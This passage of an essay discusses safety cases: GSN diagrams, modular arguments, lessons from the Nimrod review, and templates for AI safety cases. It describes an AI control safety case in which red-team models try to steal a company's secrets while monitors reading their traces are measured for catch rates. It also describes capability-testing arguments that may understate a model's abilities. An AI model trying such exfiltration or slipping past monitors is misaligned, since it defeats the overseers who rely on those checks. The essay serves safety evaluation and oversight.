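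The drawing would probably help readers find some flaws but not others. A goal with nothing beneath it should be easier to spot in a tree than in prose, for the same reason that the pulley sketch was easier to use than the list. But the circle that represents a test report looks the same even if the report describes the wrong version, so the reader has to open the report to find out.

### Splitting the argument into modules

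The Nimrod-era drawings were yards long partly because arguments branch quickly. If each claim rests on three smaller ones, a tree with four levels below the top goal has

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 claims

before anyone adds evidence or context. That is already at least twice the size that Störrle recommends for a diagram. The military manual follows one line of argument, from "the aircraft is acceptably safe" to the training records of its crew. Its numbered claims go up to 20, and it leaves several of those undeveloped.

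GSN has a modular form to deal with this. Its main feature is the away goal, which *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop* (2021) describes as a claim from another module that supports the argument in the current one. In the pump example, the battery could have its own module that argues for the claim "the pump always has 60 units of energy". The pump's argument would use that claim without repeating its support.

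Denney, Pai and Whiteside (2013), in *Hierarchical Safety Cases*, extended GSN so that readers can view an argument at different levels of detail. For example, a manager could look at ten boxes while a specialist opened one of them to see the detail inside. They defined this hierarchy mathematically and built it into AdvoCATE, an editor for safety cases.

Both methods make a large argument easier to navigate. They also bring back the difficulties people had with split process diagrams, because a weakness may lie between modules. In an example from the nuclear regulator's guide, an early part of a safety case includes the assumption that two safety systems are too far apart for one fire to reach both. Later parts present this as a fact, though nobody has shown it. In a modular argument, an engineer could cite the assumption in later modules as an away goal, and it would look just like a well-supported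 claim.

The guide describes a related failure with large cases, in which people approve each document separately and then assume the whole is sound. For sites with several facilities, it recommends an additional safety case covering shared services and dependencies between facilities. This makes someone explicitly responsible for answering the global questions and for checking that each borrowed claim applies in its new context. A claim that the pump always has 60 units may be true in normal operation but false during a power cut, when the pump needs them.

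### Safety cases for AI

AI researchers have started to write templates for safety cases, and the best-known ones rely mainly on testing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), a group that includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, published one for the claim that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. It works as follows:

1. List the ways in which the model could help someone carry out a harmful attack.
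2. For each one, choose test tasks that a model would have to manage before it could give that help.
3. Specify how to run the tests, including what tools the model gets.
4. Use the results as evidence that the model cannot do the tasks.

This argument does not rely mainly on people inspecting the model's internals. Its weak point is similar to the detection claim in the pump example, since a model may fail a task only because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. The argument also no longer holds once a model succeeds at the tasks.

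A developer could then argue that safeguards would stop the model from doing harm. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through this argument for an imaginary AI agent with access to a company's secrets. One team builds models that try to steal the secrets in a realistic copy of the company's systems, and the developer measures how often they succeed. The argument needs three claims: the team tried hard enough, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the copy, and the developer estimated the real risk cautiously from the test.

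Reading traces can give substantial support to an argument like this, because monitoring is one of the safeguards under attack. If people or software read the agents' traces, the exercise measures how often they catch a theft, a detection rate that is missing from a statement such as "experts reviewed the traces".

Inspection of a model's internals would be harder to use in this way. Attribution graphs fall short on all three claims in the pump argument because they cover only the tokens someone traced, depend on an imperfect copy of the model, and have no measured detection rate.

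Nimrod suggests a broader objection to safety cases for AI. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence could physically inspect the aircraft, which had been flying for 30 years, and still produced a false account of it. AI developers understand their products less well, and many of them want to release quickly. Kelly described the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write after finishing a design, when the only honest alternatives are to change the product or restrict its use. A company that began its safety case a month before launch would also be tempted to justify the product instead of changing it or restricting its use.

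Kelly also warned that safety cases need people with the skill to criticise them, and that such people are often missing. A government that received a 500-page argument from an AI company would need staff who could challenge it and had time to trace its claims to the evidence.

However, someone has to decide whether to release a model even if nobody writes a safety case, and that person will have some argument in mind. Writing it down lets others criticize it, and can improve it even before they see it. In the military manual's example, the natural claim is that all of an aircraft's crew are qualified. Anyone who tries to support this will find that it is false, since trainees fly too, so the claim becomes that everyone is either qualified or being taught by a qualified instructor. An AI developer who tried to support "the model never deceives users" would probably have to narrow the claim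 in the same way, to one about particular tests.

In the 2018 interviews, the two participants with the most experience of safety cases also said that safety cases help with new kinds of system, for which no rules exist yet. Haddon-Cave had more reason than most to give up on safety cases, but he still called them "invaluable" if people use them properly. In a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

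Safety cases are easier to justify when people use them to find out what they don't know than when they use them to obtain permission. A regulator could encourage the first use by asking for the detection rate behind every clean review, and by choosing several branches of the argument without warning and following each one to the original evidence. It could also pay outsiders to write the best argument that the system is unsafe.

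Any approval would apply only in the context stated at the top of the argument, such as "version 3, at one plant". AI developers retrain their models and give them new tools far more often than a nuclear station replaces its shutdown software. After each change, someone would have to mark every piece of evidence in the argument that came from the old version and decide which tests and reviews to repeat.
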